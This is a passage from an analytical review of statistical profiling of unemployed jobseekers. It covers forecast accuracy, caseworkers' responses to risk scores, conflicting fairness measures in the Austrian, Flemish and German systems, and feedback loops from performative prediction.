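The forest correctly identifies as many people as the points score while selecting twelve fewer. But changing the forest's threshold affects the result far more than replacing the points score with the forest. At the more generous threshold, the forest is less accurate than classing nobody as high-risk, but that is a poor reason to reject it.

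Junquera and Kern describe the threshold that maximises J as assuming equal social costs for both errors. That would be true only if half of all spells were long, but about a quarter of the spells from 2017 to 2020 were. The threshold therefore in effect treated missing one jobseeker who would have a long spell as about as bad as three false alarms. An agency might well agree with that ratio, but it should know that using this threshold means choosing it.

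The forest was also far better calibrated on these spells. Its estimates were off by 3.7 percentage points on average, against 22.3 for the points score read as a probability. The comparison is slightly unfair to the points score, which the Catalan service designed for matching people to programmes and tracking their progress, not for forecasting. The forest was less accurate on the full 2022 data, which include programme participants. It predicted nearly twice as many long spells as occurred, and its average error was 14.7 points. A likely reason is that the training years included 2020, when a third of new spells became long, compared with only a sixth in 2022. The forest still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.758. After a shock like the pandemic, an agency could still use such a model to decide whom to see first, but it should not tell people their estimated probability.

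### Caseworkers and jobseekers as forecasters

Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, compared three forecasts for the same 1,158 people in Germany. All were over 25, had recently lost their jobs and were receiving unemployment insurance benefits. An independent survey company asked them how likely they were to find a job in the next six months. Their caseworkers, usually after a first meeting of about 50 minutes, had recorded whether they expected the person to be back in work within six months. The third forecast came from a random forest trained on the previous year's records.

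About 53% of the jobseekers found work in time. The caseworkers predicted that 53% would, the forest 67%, and the jobseekers themselves 80%. Almost half of the jobseekers were completely certain that they would. The caseworkers got the total right but were the least accurate about individuals. Their predictions were correct for 59.7% of people, compared with 63.0% for the jobseekers' and 64.7% for the forest's, though these differences could be due to chance. Predicting that everyone would find work in time would have been correct for 53%.

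The ranking depends on which error the agency most wants to avoid. The caseworkers were best at identifying people who would stay unemployed, because they were the most pessimistic, but they still missed 43% of these people. The jobseekers' own forecasts were best for avoiding spending money on people who would soon be back at work, because few jobseekers expected to stay unemployed.

The three forecasts also draw on different information. Van den Berg and colleagues found that adding the jobseekers' answers to the forest's forecast raised the share of variation explained from 8.4% to 13.0%, and adding the caseworkers' judgment as well raised it to 14.0%. A simple rule that predicts a person will find work quickly only if both the forest and the jobseeker predict it was right for 66.2% of people, but it has not been tested on new data. Asking people is cheap, but their answers might change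 if they knew that optimism would lose them a counselling place. For that reason, van den Berg and colleagues advise against having the caseworker ask the question.

Ernst and colleagues conclude that Flemish counsellors also have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects beyond the algorithm's risk score. An interview can reveal things that the records do not contain, such as that someone has a job offer pending or has stopped opening letters. Neither the German nor the Flemish comparison shows whether caseworkers can also judge who would benefit from counselling.

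### What caseworkers do with a prediction

The best-known test of whether caseworkers use such systems took place in Switzerland. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007) describes a system that predicted how each client would fare on each available programme and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, received the system, while the other half worked as before. All of them remained entirely free to choose the programme.

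According to Räz, the trial covered 21 offices and found no statistically significant effect on employment. But the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so this result is little evidence of whether the suggestions were any good. Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers need stronger incentives to comply. In the 2009 journal version, they add that caseworkers seem to have been hostile to such systems wherever agencies tried them.

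Sweden came closer to making its profiling tool compulsory. From January 2012, caseworkers had to fill in an online questionnaire for every openly unemployed person they registered. The tool returned one of four results, from "very good" prospects to a need for support, and caseworkers had to consider the result but could decide otherwise. Assadi and Lundin (2014) surveyed a random sample of 3,000 caseworkers for *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* ("Uniformity and accuracy in labour market policy"), and 1,970 replied.

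The caseworkers said they used the tool in about 80% of registrations, although unpublished figures from the agency suggested much lower use. About 60% admitted that they had more than once or twice filled in an answer without asking the jobseeker. Their decisions matched the tool's recommendation in roughly half of cases, and they would have made some of those decisions without it. Overall, 45% had a negative opinion of the tool and 20% had a positive one. The most common complaint was lack of time, and about half said the results could be misleading.

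The tool was partly meant to ensure that similar people got similar treatment. To test this, Assadi and Lundin gave all the caseworkers the same fictional case: a motivated jobseeker in their forties, with schooling from abroad, several long spells of unemployment and the tool's third result, "consider need for support". Just over 60% of caseworkers would have offered early help. Colleagues in the same office also disagreed, and only about four offices in ten had more than 70% of their caseworkers give the same answer. No control group saw the case without the tool's result, so opinions might have been even more divided without it.

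Between 60% and 70% of managers thought that their staff followed the recommendation in more than half of cases, but fewer than 40% of caseworkers said that they did. A head office that relied on managers' reports would have greatly overestimated the tool's influence on decisions.

Caseworkers can also respond to a score without doing what the agency wants. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment from 2013 and 2014 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers. After the first meeting with a jobseeker, caseworkers recorded how long they expected that person to be unemployed. In a randomly chosen half of cases, they then saw an algorithm's prediction. The prediction was meant to direct more effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment.

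Caseworkers instead put the extra effort into people with short predictions. When they saw a prediction of 90 days or less, they were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, and these jobseekers found work sooner, with no sign of worse jobs. People with long predictions did not benefit in this way. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. They assume that supervisors could see the predictions and would blame the caseworker if a supposedly easy case dragged on. Consistent with this, caseworkers who had not seen the algorithm's prediction did not favour people they themselves expected to find work quickly. But the experiment did not observe what supervisors thought, and three other kinds of effort (sanctions, programme places and required applications) hardly changed.

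The predictions were poor. In the training data they were off by 58 to 93 days on average, which seemed accurate enough to use. In the experiment, however, they explained less than 1% of the variation in the length of unemployment, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own forecasts. A "short" prediction was therefore a very weak guide to a person's real prospects, but it still changed how caseworkers treated them.

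### Is an ignored score a loss or a safeguard?

On one reading, ignoring a score wastes useful information. If the German random forest really is more accurate than the caseworkers, an agency that lets them overrule it will miss people at risk of long-term unemployment whom it could have identified. Inconsistent decisions also harm jobseekers. In the Swedish test case, whether the person got early help depended on which caseworker they saw, and no theory of fairness recommends deciding that way.

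On the other reading, caseworkers who ignore a score are doing their job. In Fribourg, their forecasts were weak but still better than the algorithm's, so forcing them to follow it would have made the forecasts worse. But in about 60% of cases the algorithm's prediction would have moved the caseworker's forecast in the right direction, so a sensible caseworker would have given it some weight. Even when a score is accurate, caseworkers may be right to offer a counselling place to someone else if they think counselling would not help the person at the top of the list.

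A score that caseworkers always follow is just as hard to interpret. They may have checked it each time and found it reasonable, or they may have stopped checking. Räz mentions a Polish tool as an example of the second, where caseworkers disengaged from a process that had become automatic in practice. In 20% of cases in Catalonia, caseworkers changed the group that the rules had assigned. Nobody can say whether that was too many or too few without knowing what happened to those people.

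An agency first needs to record what caseworkers would decide before they see the score, so that it can distinguish agreement from deference. If caseworkers agree with the score in 95% of cases after seeing it, but would have agreed in only 60% beforehand, they are deferring to it in many cases. Fribourg did part of this by collecting caseworkers' own forecasts, but not their intended decisions.

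The agency then has to find out whether the caseworker or the score is right when they disagree. It could let the caseworker's decision stand in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements and follow the score in the other half, with the same number of places on both sides. The choice has to be random because the people whom caseworkers move up the list get more help than those they leave alone, so the two groups' outcomes can't be compared directly. Cases of agreement can be left out, since the decision is the same either way. Suppose that about 40% of the people in dispute become long-term unemployed. To measure a difference to within three percentage points, the agency would need about 2,000 disagreements on each side. If caseworkers and the score disagree in one case in five, that takes 20,000 new jobseekers, roughly six weeks' worth in Räz's Swiss data, followed by a year's wait for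 the outcomes. A trial like this is easier to defend for offers of counselling than for checks or sanctions.

Adding a group of caseworkers who never see a score would show whether the system as a whole is worth having. Van den Berg and colleagues also call for a randomised trial to test whether predictions are useful in practice.

Somebody would still have to choose the outcome for comparing caseworkers' decisions with the scores in the lottery. Suppose a caseworker passes over a jobseeker with a higher score and gives the place to Marta, who finds work easily but never for long, and Marta gets a permanent job as a result. If the trial counts only spells of unemployment longer than twelve months, the caseworker's decision will count as a mistake. Agencies should therefore measure pay and job stability as well as time on the register, and ask caseworkers to write down why they depart from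 a score.

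## Who bears the errors, and can the model be made fair?

Caseworkers and models will both keep making mistakes, and these may affect some groups more than others. A model that classifies 70% of jobseekers correctly may do so for a much smaller share of immigrants, or it may make one kind of error about women and another about men. Researchers measure fairness in several ways, and a model that is fair by one measure is often unfair by another.

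### Three measures and why they conflict

A profiling model has *equal selection rates* if it classes the same share of each group as high-risk, whatever happens to those people later. It has *equal error rates* if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. That means it wrongly selects the same share of the people who would have found work in time, and misses the same share of those who become long-term unemployed. It is *calibrated within groups* if a score means the same for everyone, so that about 60% of the women with a score of 60% become long-term unemployed, and about 60% of the men. For two groups $a$ and $b$, with $\hat Y = 1$ for a person the model selects and $s$ for the score:

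$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Equal selection rates:}\quad & P(\hat Y=1 \mid a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid b) \\
\text{Equal error rates:}\quad & P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } 1 \\
\text{Calibration:}\quad & P(Y=1 \mid s,\, a) = P(Y=1 \mid s,\, b) = s
\end{aligned}$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 older and 100 younger people register as unemployed. Forty of the older people and 20 of the younger people will become long-term unemployed. The model gives each person a score of 60% or 10%, and the agency selects everyone who scores 60%.

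| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 60 people, of whom 36 become long-term unemployed | 20 people, of whom 12 do |
| Score of 10% | 40 people, of whom 4 do | 80 people, of whom 8 do |
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrongly selected, among those who find work in time | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Missed, among the long-term unemployed | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet the model is four times as likely to wrongly select an older person who would have found work as a younger one, and four times as likely to miss a younger person who needed help as an older one. Older people are also three times as likely to be selected, although they are twice as likely to become long-term unemployed.

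Better programming would not remove the conflict, because the measures are tied together arithmetically. If $p$ is the share of a group that becomes long-term unemployed and $v$ is the precision (the share of those selected who do), then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different values of $p$, their false alarm rates must differ unless the model never selects anyone wrongly. No employment service has such a model.

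An agency can still equalise one of the other measures by treating people with the same score differently depending on their age. To get equal selection rates with the same 80 places, it would pass over 20 older people with a score of 60% and select 20 younger people with a score of 10%. To get nearly equal error rates, it could pass over 14 older people and add 18 younger ones.

| What the agency equalises | Older people selected | Younger people selected | Long-term unemployed reached |
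|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a score | 60 | 20 | 48 of 60 |
| Selection rates | 40 | 40 | 38 of 60 |
| Error rates | 46 | 38 | 41 of 60 |

### False alarms in Flanders

Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven examined the Flemish profiling tool in a 2021 *Journal of Social Policy* article. They counted how many jobseekers who found work within six months had been classed as high-risk by the model. At the threshold that made the model most accurate, jobseekers of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been misclassified this way. The model did not use origin as a predictor, but it used characteristics correlated with origin, such as language skills. Older and disabled jobseekers were also more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk.

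A simple rule-based method was less accurate than the model but also less unequal. As Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, the gap was widest when a strict threshold classed few people as high-risk, because many of those few were of foreign origin. A looser threshold narrows the gap by adding more people of Belgian origin to the high-risk group, but it reduces accuracy. Classing everybody as high-risk would eliminate the gap, but the agency would then have no reason to use the model.

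The figures describe the tool soon after its introduction in 2018, and the Flemish service may have changed it since. Desiere and Struyven call the gap discrimination. But Flemish counsellors see high-risk jobseekers first, so because of this error, people of foreign origin more often get help they could have done without. This may put them at a disadvantage if they don't welcome the appointment, or if a caseworker or employer thinks less of them because of the high-risk label.

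### The dispute over AMAS's weights

In Austria, people argued more about the weights that AMAS attaches to personal traits than about error rates. The table shows some of the weights that Holl and colleagues printed for the short-term model. Each row again starts from the young Austrian man with a steady work record and no earlier unemployment, and changes only the traits named.

| | Weight | Chance of 90 days' work in seven months |
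|---|---|---|
| Young man described above | none | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Man with a health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |

A man's care duties do not affect his score. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2019), a journalist at the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, argued in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that giving women and disabled people lower scores was very likely illegal.

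The AMS chairman defended the weights in his 2019 letter to the equal treatment ombud, writing that they only record what had happened to earlier jobseekers. The developers had tested care duties for both sexes and found that they lowered women's chances but not men's. He added that being a woman raises the score in the models for the long-term unemployed. He also pointed out that the agency had so far only sorted people and had not treated anyone differently because of the result. The agency held that the system captures the "harsh reality" of the labour market, in a phrase that Allhutter and colleagues quote.

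Allhutter and colleagues reply that this reality includes discrimination by employers, and that AMAS uses it as a reason to give the same people less support. Groups that employers have treated badly are more likely to end up in the low group. The categories are also crude, because the model makes the same deduction for women in every sector, even though employers in some sectors prefer women, and it reduces every kind of illness and disability to a yes or a no. The AMS at first cited a policy of spending equally on men and women as a safeguard, but that policy was later dropped. The chairman's letter says that women would still get more than their share of support, though not necessarily half the budget.

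Both sides have a point, but neither argument establishes whether a lower score leaves a woman with more help or less. The printed model determines only who enters the high group, which is for people with a probability above 66%. One of the young men described earlier, with one short spell of unemployment, scored 68% and was in the high group. A woman with the same record scores 65%, which puts her in the middle group, where the AMS planned to spend the most. The deduction therefore gets her more support, which she would probably have lost if the agency had deleted it, as some critics might have wished.

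Other models determine who enters the low group. According to the chairman, women were under-represented in both the low and high groups, while older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group. The critics' case is therefore stronger for age than for gender. Even for older people, its strength depends on what the low group would get. The chairman wrote that people in this group could choose between the agency's own counsellors and outside centres that offered at least twice as much contact. He also planned to pay employers higher subsidies for hiring people with poorer chances. Allhutter and colleagues note that the services for this group were meant to use fewer resources than ordinary training. Both accounts may be right, since frequent meetings can cost less than a training course, but an older jobseeker who wanted the course would still have lost out.

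### Young jobseekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test AMAS against fairness measures with data on real jobseekers. They used a survey of people who had registered in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official employment records, and kept the 678 who were under 25. They rebuilt the AMAS model for young adults from its published weights and checked its forecasts on 30% of the sample, about 200 people. Because the AMS does not put people under 25 in the low group, the model assigned each person to either the middle group or the high group, which gets less support.

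The model misclassified 33% of the jobseekers in the sample. Only about a third of the sample found enough work to count as a success, so an agency that put everyone in the middle group would have made hardly more mistakes. Half of the people the model placed in the high group did not find enough work, although the AMS documentation had reported that 73% of such forecasts were correct.

In this model, being a woman adds 0.20 to the score, while care duties, which again count only for women, subtract 1.05. Young women in the sample were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find enough work, but the model exaggerated this difference. The published ratios imply that it put about a fifth of the women and fewer than 2% of the men in the high group. Among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly placed in the high group was 19 percentage points higher for women. Nearly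 everyone who would have lost support by mistake was therefore a woman, even though being a woman raised the score.

Achterhold and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap in AMAS and in a logistic regression they fitted to the same data. *Reweighing* changes how much each past case counts when analysts fit the model. A woman who had not found work counted as 1.10 cases and a woman who had as 0.85, which weakened the association between being a woman and success in the data. *Learning fair representations* replaces the original data with a simplified version that hides a person's gender. *Fair logistic regression* sets a limit during fitting on how strongly the forecast can depend on gender. *Equalised odds postprocessing* changes the fitted model's classifications by using different thresholds for women and men.

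| Model | Correct forecasts | Wrongly in the high group, among those without enough work | Gap in that rate (women minus men) | Gap in share put in the high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMAS with postprocessing | 64% | 11% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 13% | 23 points | 30 points |
| with reweighing | 66% | 11% | 9 points | 10 points |
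| with fair representations | 64% | 19% | 6 points | 9 points |
| with fairness limits in fitting | 66% | 13% | 0 points | 12 points |
| with postprocessing | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

Every method narrowed both gaps and lowered accuracy by between three and five points. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that such methods can be useful in practice. They note that equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict in theory, but in their data an improvement in one usually came with an improvement in the other. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that exaggerates a difference between groups can improve on both measures before they start to conflict.

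The downside of postprocessing is more worrying when we look at who is affected. It raised the share of people without enough work whom AMAS wrongly placed in the high group from 7% to 11%. Judging by the figures, the rate for women fell from about 19% to about 14%, while the rate for men rose from almost nothing to nearly 10%. The method made the errors more equal largely by making new mistakes about men, and more people in total would have missed out on support. A minister could defend that result, but would have to justify it to the men affected.

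All these percentages are based on very few people. The original AMAS model put only about 20 of the roughly 200 people in the sample in the high group, so a few different cases could have changed the gaps noticeably. The sample also comes from one city in 2014, and the published weights are a simplified version of the system. The study shows that the Austrian model could favour men in the allocation of help, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

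### Opposite results from one model in Germany

Kern, Bach, Mautner and Kreuter had much more data for their German case study. They trained several types of model on records of earlier unemployment and tested them on 86,692 spells of unemployment that began in 2015 and 89,710 that began in 2016. They then applied three priority rules to the same risk scores. The first selected the 10% of spells with the highest risk, and the second selected the top 25%. The third selected the middle 50% and was modelled on the Austrian plan.

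The table gives the results that Kern and colleagues reported in 2021 for gradient boosting, their most accurate model, in the 2016 data. The model used neither gender nor nationality as a predictor.

| | Foreign nationals minus Germans | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spells that became long-term | −2 points | +1 point |
| Share selected, highest 10% of risks | −6 points | +3 points |
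| Share selected, highest 25% of risks | −12 points | +7 points |
| Share selected, middle 50% of risks | +23 points | −3 points |

When the agency selects only 10% of spells, a six-point gap means a foreign national is roughly half as likely as a German to be selected. If it helps the middle group instead, foreign nationals are much more likely than Germans to get a place. Comparing only people who had finished upper secondary school reduced the gaps to −3, −7 and +19 points, so education explains only part of them.

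In the 2024 version of the study, Kern and colleagues found that the models missed a larger share of the long-term unemployed among foreign nationals when the agency served people at the highest risk, and a smaller share when it served people at medium risk. The differences were greatest for foreign men. A likely reason is that German records contain little about work done abroad, so the models have less information about recent immigrants and give many of them a middling score. More information about their careers might narrow the gap without adjusting the models for fairness.

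The gap also depended on the type of model. For the highest 25%, it was +1 point with plain logistic regression instead of −12. But plain regression was the least accurate model overall and lost the most accuracy for particular groups. An agency that chose it because staff can read its weights and its nearly equal selection rates look fair might not notice how often it was wrong about foreigners. A penalised regression, which shrinks weights that the data do not support well, largely avoided this problem.

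Kern and colleagues also tested *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should be treated alike, by comparing each spell's classification with those of the five most similar spells. Agreement was 93% under the strictest rule but only 77% when the agency served the middle, and they count this difference against the middle rule. But much of the difference arises because the rules select different shares of spells. If an agency selected spells at random, agreement would be about 82% when it selected a tenth of them and 50% when it selected half. Compared with chance, the middle rule does not do much worse than the strictest one.

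### Which errors do harm?

In the invented example, the model misses 4 older people and wrongly selects 24. It misses 8 younger people and wrongly selects 8. With $b$ again for the good an intervention does when it reaches the right person, and $c$ for the harm it does to anyone else, the errors cost the two groups

$$\text{older: } 4b + 24c, \qquad \text{younger: } 8b + 8c$$

These are equal when $b$ is four times $c$. If $b$ is larger than that, the errors hurt the younger group more, and if it is smaller, they hurt the older group more. When the intervention is counselling that people can decline, $c$ is close to zero, so the younger group is worse off. A compulsory workshop that teaches little makes $b$ close to zero, so the older group is worse off. An auditor with every score and outcome therefore could not tell which group the model disadvantages without knowing how the agency used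 the scores.

The three studies of real jobseekers can be read in the same way.

| Group and error | If a high risk brings an offer of help | If a high risk brings a duty or a check |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign origin, Flanders: wrongly classed as high-risk | More help than they needed | More needless duties |
| Young women, Vienna: wrongly classed as having good prospects | Less help than they needed | Fewer duties |
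| Foreign nationals, Germany, highest risks first: missed | Less help than they needed | Fewer duties |

Each fairness measure therefore reflects a view of what the intervention is. Requiring equal false alarm rates mainly protects people from burdens they should not have to carry, while requiring the model to miss the same share of each group protects people from being overlooked. Equal selection rates make sense if every group has the same claim to a place regardless of its risk, which few people believe about counselling for the long-term unemployed.

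None of these measures reflects whether the help works. Karl and Otto would each count as one missed person in an error rate, although Karl had far more to gain from counselling. Two groups could have the same error rate while one of them lost nearly all the benefit. A fair forecast also does not guarantee a fair result later. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, found that models that met such measures did not necessarily close the gap in unemployment between women and men.

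One reasonable response is to separate the forecast from the decision. Kern and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for accurate predictions in every group, and that the agency should address inequality when it allocates support. Calibration is a sensible minimum, because an agency cannot weigh $b$ against $c$ if a score of 60% corresponds to different risks for women and men. But calibration is not neutral, because an agency that relies on it and applies one threshold to everyone accepts whatever error rates follow. In the invented example, that means missing 40% of the younger people who needed help.

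Some differences may be worth keeping. The German model selected more women than men among the highest risks, and the gap was larger than the real difference in long-term unemployment. An analyst who wanted equal selection rates would remove it. But the German Social Code says that employment support should improve women's chances and remove existing disadvantages, and Kern and colleagues point out that an agency could keep the gap for that reason. Keeping it is a plausible way to follow the law if the selected women are offered counselling, but if they are ordered to attend a workshop, more women than men have to go.

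## Can profiling make its own predictions come true?

To test a model's accuracy or fairness, analysts compare its forecasts with what later happened to people. But by then the agency has acted on the forecasts. If its help works, or if being passed over does harm, acting on the forecast changes the outcome that analysts compare it with. That outcome then enters the records the agency uses to fit its next model. This is a *feedback loop*, in which decisions based on a model change the data later used to judge or retrain it.

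### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose an agency serves two districts, North and South. In both, 60% of jobseekers become long-term unemployed without help and 40% with it. For years the agency had counsellors only in North, so everyone there got help and nobody in South did. Its records therefore show a risk of 40% in North and 60% in South. A model fitted to these records predicts a higher risk for people in South, although the districts differed only in where the counsellors worked. The records include the effect of past help, but the agency could not tell it apart from a real difference between the districts, even with ten more years of the same records.

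The agency now uses the model to decide who gets help. It has places for half of all jobseekers, and each year it fits a new model to the latest records. The table gives the risks for North and South, in that order.

| Rule | Forecast, year 1 | Outcome, year 1 | Forecast, year 2 | Outcome, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip people with poor prospects | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% |
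| Highest risk first | 40%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| Lottery | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

If the agency skips people with poor prospects, North keeps all the help and retraining produces the same model. South never gets a place because its predicted risk is high, and that prediction stays correct only because South gets no help. If the agency serves the highest risk first, the help moves to South, where the risk falls to 40%, while North's rises to 60%. After the next retraining the help goes back to North, and it continues to switch districts each time the model is retrained.

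All three rules leave half of jobseekers long-term unemployed. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would prefer the first rule, because its forecasts are exactly right every year. The second rule's forecasts are wrong by 20 points in both districts every year, but each district gets help every other year.

The swings would stop if the agency pooled all its records instead of using only the latest year. The help would then stay in South until South had received it for as many years as North. At that point both districts would average 50%, and the agency could choose between them by drawing lots. Pooling would make no difference to South under the first rule, because every year's records show the same gap.

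### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights and $Z$ for a person's characteristics and outcome. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that arises when the agency uses model $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on one person. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

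$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

In ordinary training, analysts treat the data as fixed. Here the data change with the model, so there are two ways for a model to be "best":

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{PR}(\theta)$$

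A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that arise from using it, so retraining gives the same model again. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts this more plainly, saying that the data a stable model produces cannot refute it. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of any model once each model's effects on people are included. Stability is not a reason to recommend a model, since the model that keeps help from South for ever is stable.

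Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Serving the highest risk first breaks the second condition, because a small change in the scores can move all the places from one district to the other if it changes which district scores higher. Under that rule, a model that forecasts 50% for both districts is stable if a lottery breaks the tie, but yearly retraining on the latest records never reaches it. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the question of when retraining leads to a stable model is still a main topic in the field.

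Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, examine the same problem for medical risk scores. They assume that people with higher scores get more help and that each new model is fitted only to the latest outcomes. Suppose a group of similar jobseekers each have a 60% risk without help. If each point of the score leads to enough help to cut the risk by half a percentage point, successive models will give them scores of 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. If each point cuts the risk by a full percentage point, the scores will alternate between 60% and 0% forever.

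An agency can misread even the settled score. The 40% is the person's risk *with* the help that a score of 40% brings, so an agency that took it for the risk without help would underestimate how much the person needs it. Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. Once most people have had the vaccine, the recorded risk of flu is low, and someone might naively conclude that nobody needs vaccinating any more.

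### Discouragement and adjusted answers

A forecast of long-term unemployment is more likely to come true if it discourages the people who see it. A jobseeker who learns that their chances are poor may send fewer applications, and a counsellor who sees the forecast may put less effort into the case. Successful help makes the forecast less likely to come true.

A biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper can be adapted to show the result. Suppose that two groups would have risks of 60% and 40% if nobody saw a score, and that each point a score is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual risk by a fifth of a point. The first model forecasts 60% and 40%, and the outcomes are 62% and 38%. A model retrained on those outcomes forecasts 62% and 38%, and the outcomes become 62.4% and 37.6%. With further retraining, the forecasts and outcomes both settle at 62.5% and 37.5%. The forecasts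 are then exactly right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 25.

The performatively optimal model is worse for the people concerned. If analysts use squared error, this model forecasts risks of 66.7% and 33.3%, although the actual risks would then be 63.3% and 36.7%. Exaggerating the forecasts reduces the error because it pushes the actual risks further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. An agency that cared only about accuracy, and took account of its own influence, would therefore harm the high-risk group more than one that simply kept retraining its model.

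The size of this effect among jobseekers is unknown. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026) finds that pessimistic jobseekers search less, but they also tend to be less employable, so their pessimism may be realistic. In a companion experiment, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a motivational intervention for pessimists raised their search by 0.9 hours a week, although their measured beliefs hardly changed. An agency can evidently affect how much people search, but neither result shows what happens when it tells someone their score is poor.

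Where a model relies on a questionnaire, jobseekers and caseworkers can also change the data directly. Jobseekers have a reason to sound less confident if confident answers would lose them a counselling place, and more confident if a poor score would send them to a compulsory workshop. A caseworker who has already decided what a client needs can enter whatever answers produce the right category. Perdomo and colleagues treat this behaviour, known as *strategic classification*, as a special case of performative prediction. Someone's recorded answers can change while their prospects stay the same, and the next model then learns from less informative answers. The Swedish caseworkers who filled in answers without asking the jobseeker had the opportunity to steer the result in this way, though lack of time would explain their behaviour just as well.

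### Judging a rule before an agency adopts it

Zezulka and Genin (2023) argue in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* that an agency should estimate how a rule will change inequality before adopting it. Fairness tests on old data cannot measure this change. Calibration and equal error rates both depend on the outcome, so a model that meets them in the old data will generally stop meeting them once it changes who gets help. What they call *prospective fairness* depends on how far apart the groups end up under the new rule.

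They illustrate the point with a small invented labour market in which 60% of women and 20% of men have care duties, which add 30 percentage points to the risk of long-term unemployment. A good education, which a fifth of people have, lowers the risk by 20 points, and so does a place on a programme. At first the agency gives places to 40% of jobseekers at random. It then fits a risk model and tries two rules, one based on Flanders and one on the Austrian plan.

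| Long-term unemployed | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places at random | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 50% |
| Highest risk first (Flemish style) | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Middle first (Austrian style) | 58% | 41% | 17 points | 49% |

Both rules use the same risk model, so no fairness test of the forecasts could distinguish between them. The middle-first rule seems slightly more efficient only because it fills places for almost 43% of people instead of 40%. In this example a place helps everyone equally, so the total benefit depends only on the number of places filled. The rule also gives men with care duties and little education a two-in-three chance of a place, while women with the same characteristics get none. If it excluded those men too, the gap would be about 15 points, still wider than under random assignment.

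For real data, Zezulka and Genin prove that an agency can estimate the result in advance:

$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=1 \mid a) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{pre}}(Y=1 \mid a,x,d)\; P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid a)\; P_{\text{post}}(d \mid a,x)$$

Here $a$ is the group, $x$ is a person's other characteristics, $d$ is the programme, and $Y=1$ means long-term unemployment. The first two terms come from existing records, and the last describes the new rule. The result holds only if the records include everything that affected both the choice of programme and the outcome. The programmes must also work as well as before, and the mix of people who register must stay the same. Some people of every kind must already have had each option that the new rule would give them. The two districts fail this last condition because nobody in South ever got help, so the records cannot show what help would do there.

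Zezulka and Genin (2024) applied the method to Swiss records from 2003. They estimated how six programmes would affect each of 32,148 jobseekers, then simulated different ways of assigning people to programmes. Vocational and computer courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search programmes seemed to raise it by about 3. In most of the simulations below, each person in turn gets the best programme for them that still has room.

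| Assignment | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| **Existing number of places** | | | | |
| Highest risk first | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Highest risk first, model made "fair" | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Middle first | 38.6% | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 points |
| Highest risk first, programme at random | 40.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% | 3.6 points |
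| **Five times as many places** | | | | |
| Highest risk first | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Highest risk first, model made "fair" | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |
| Middle first | 34.6% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 points |

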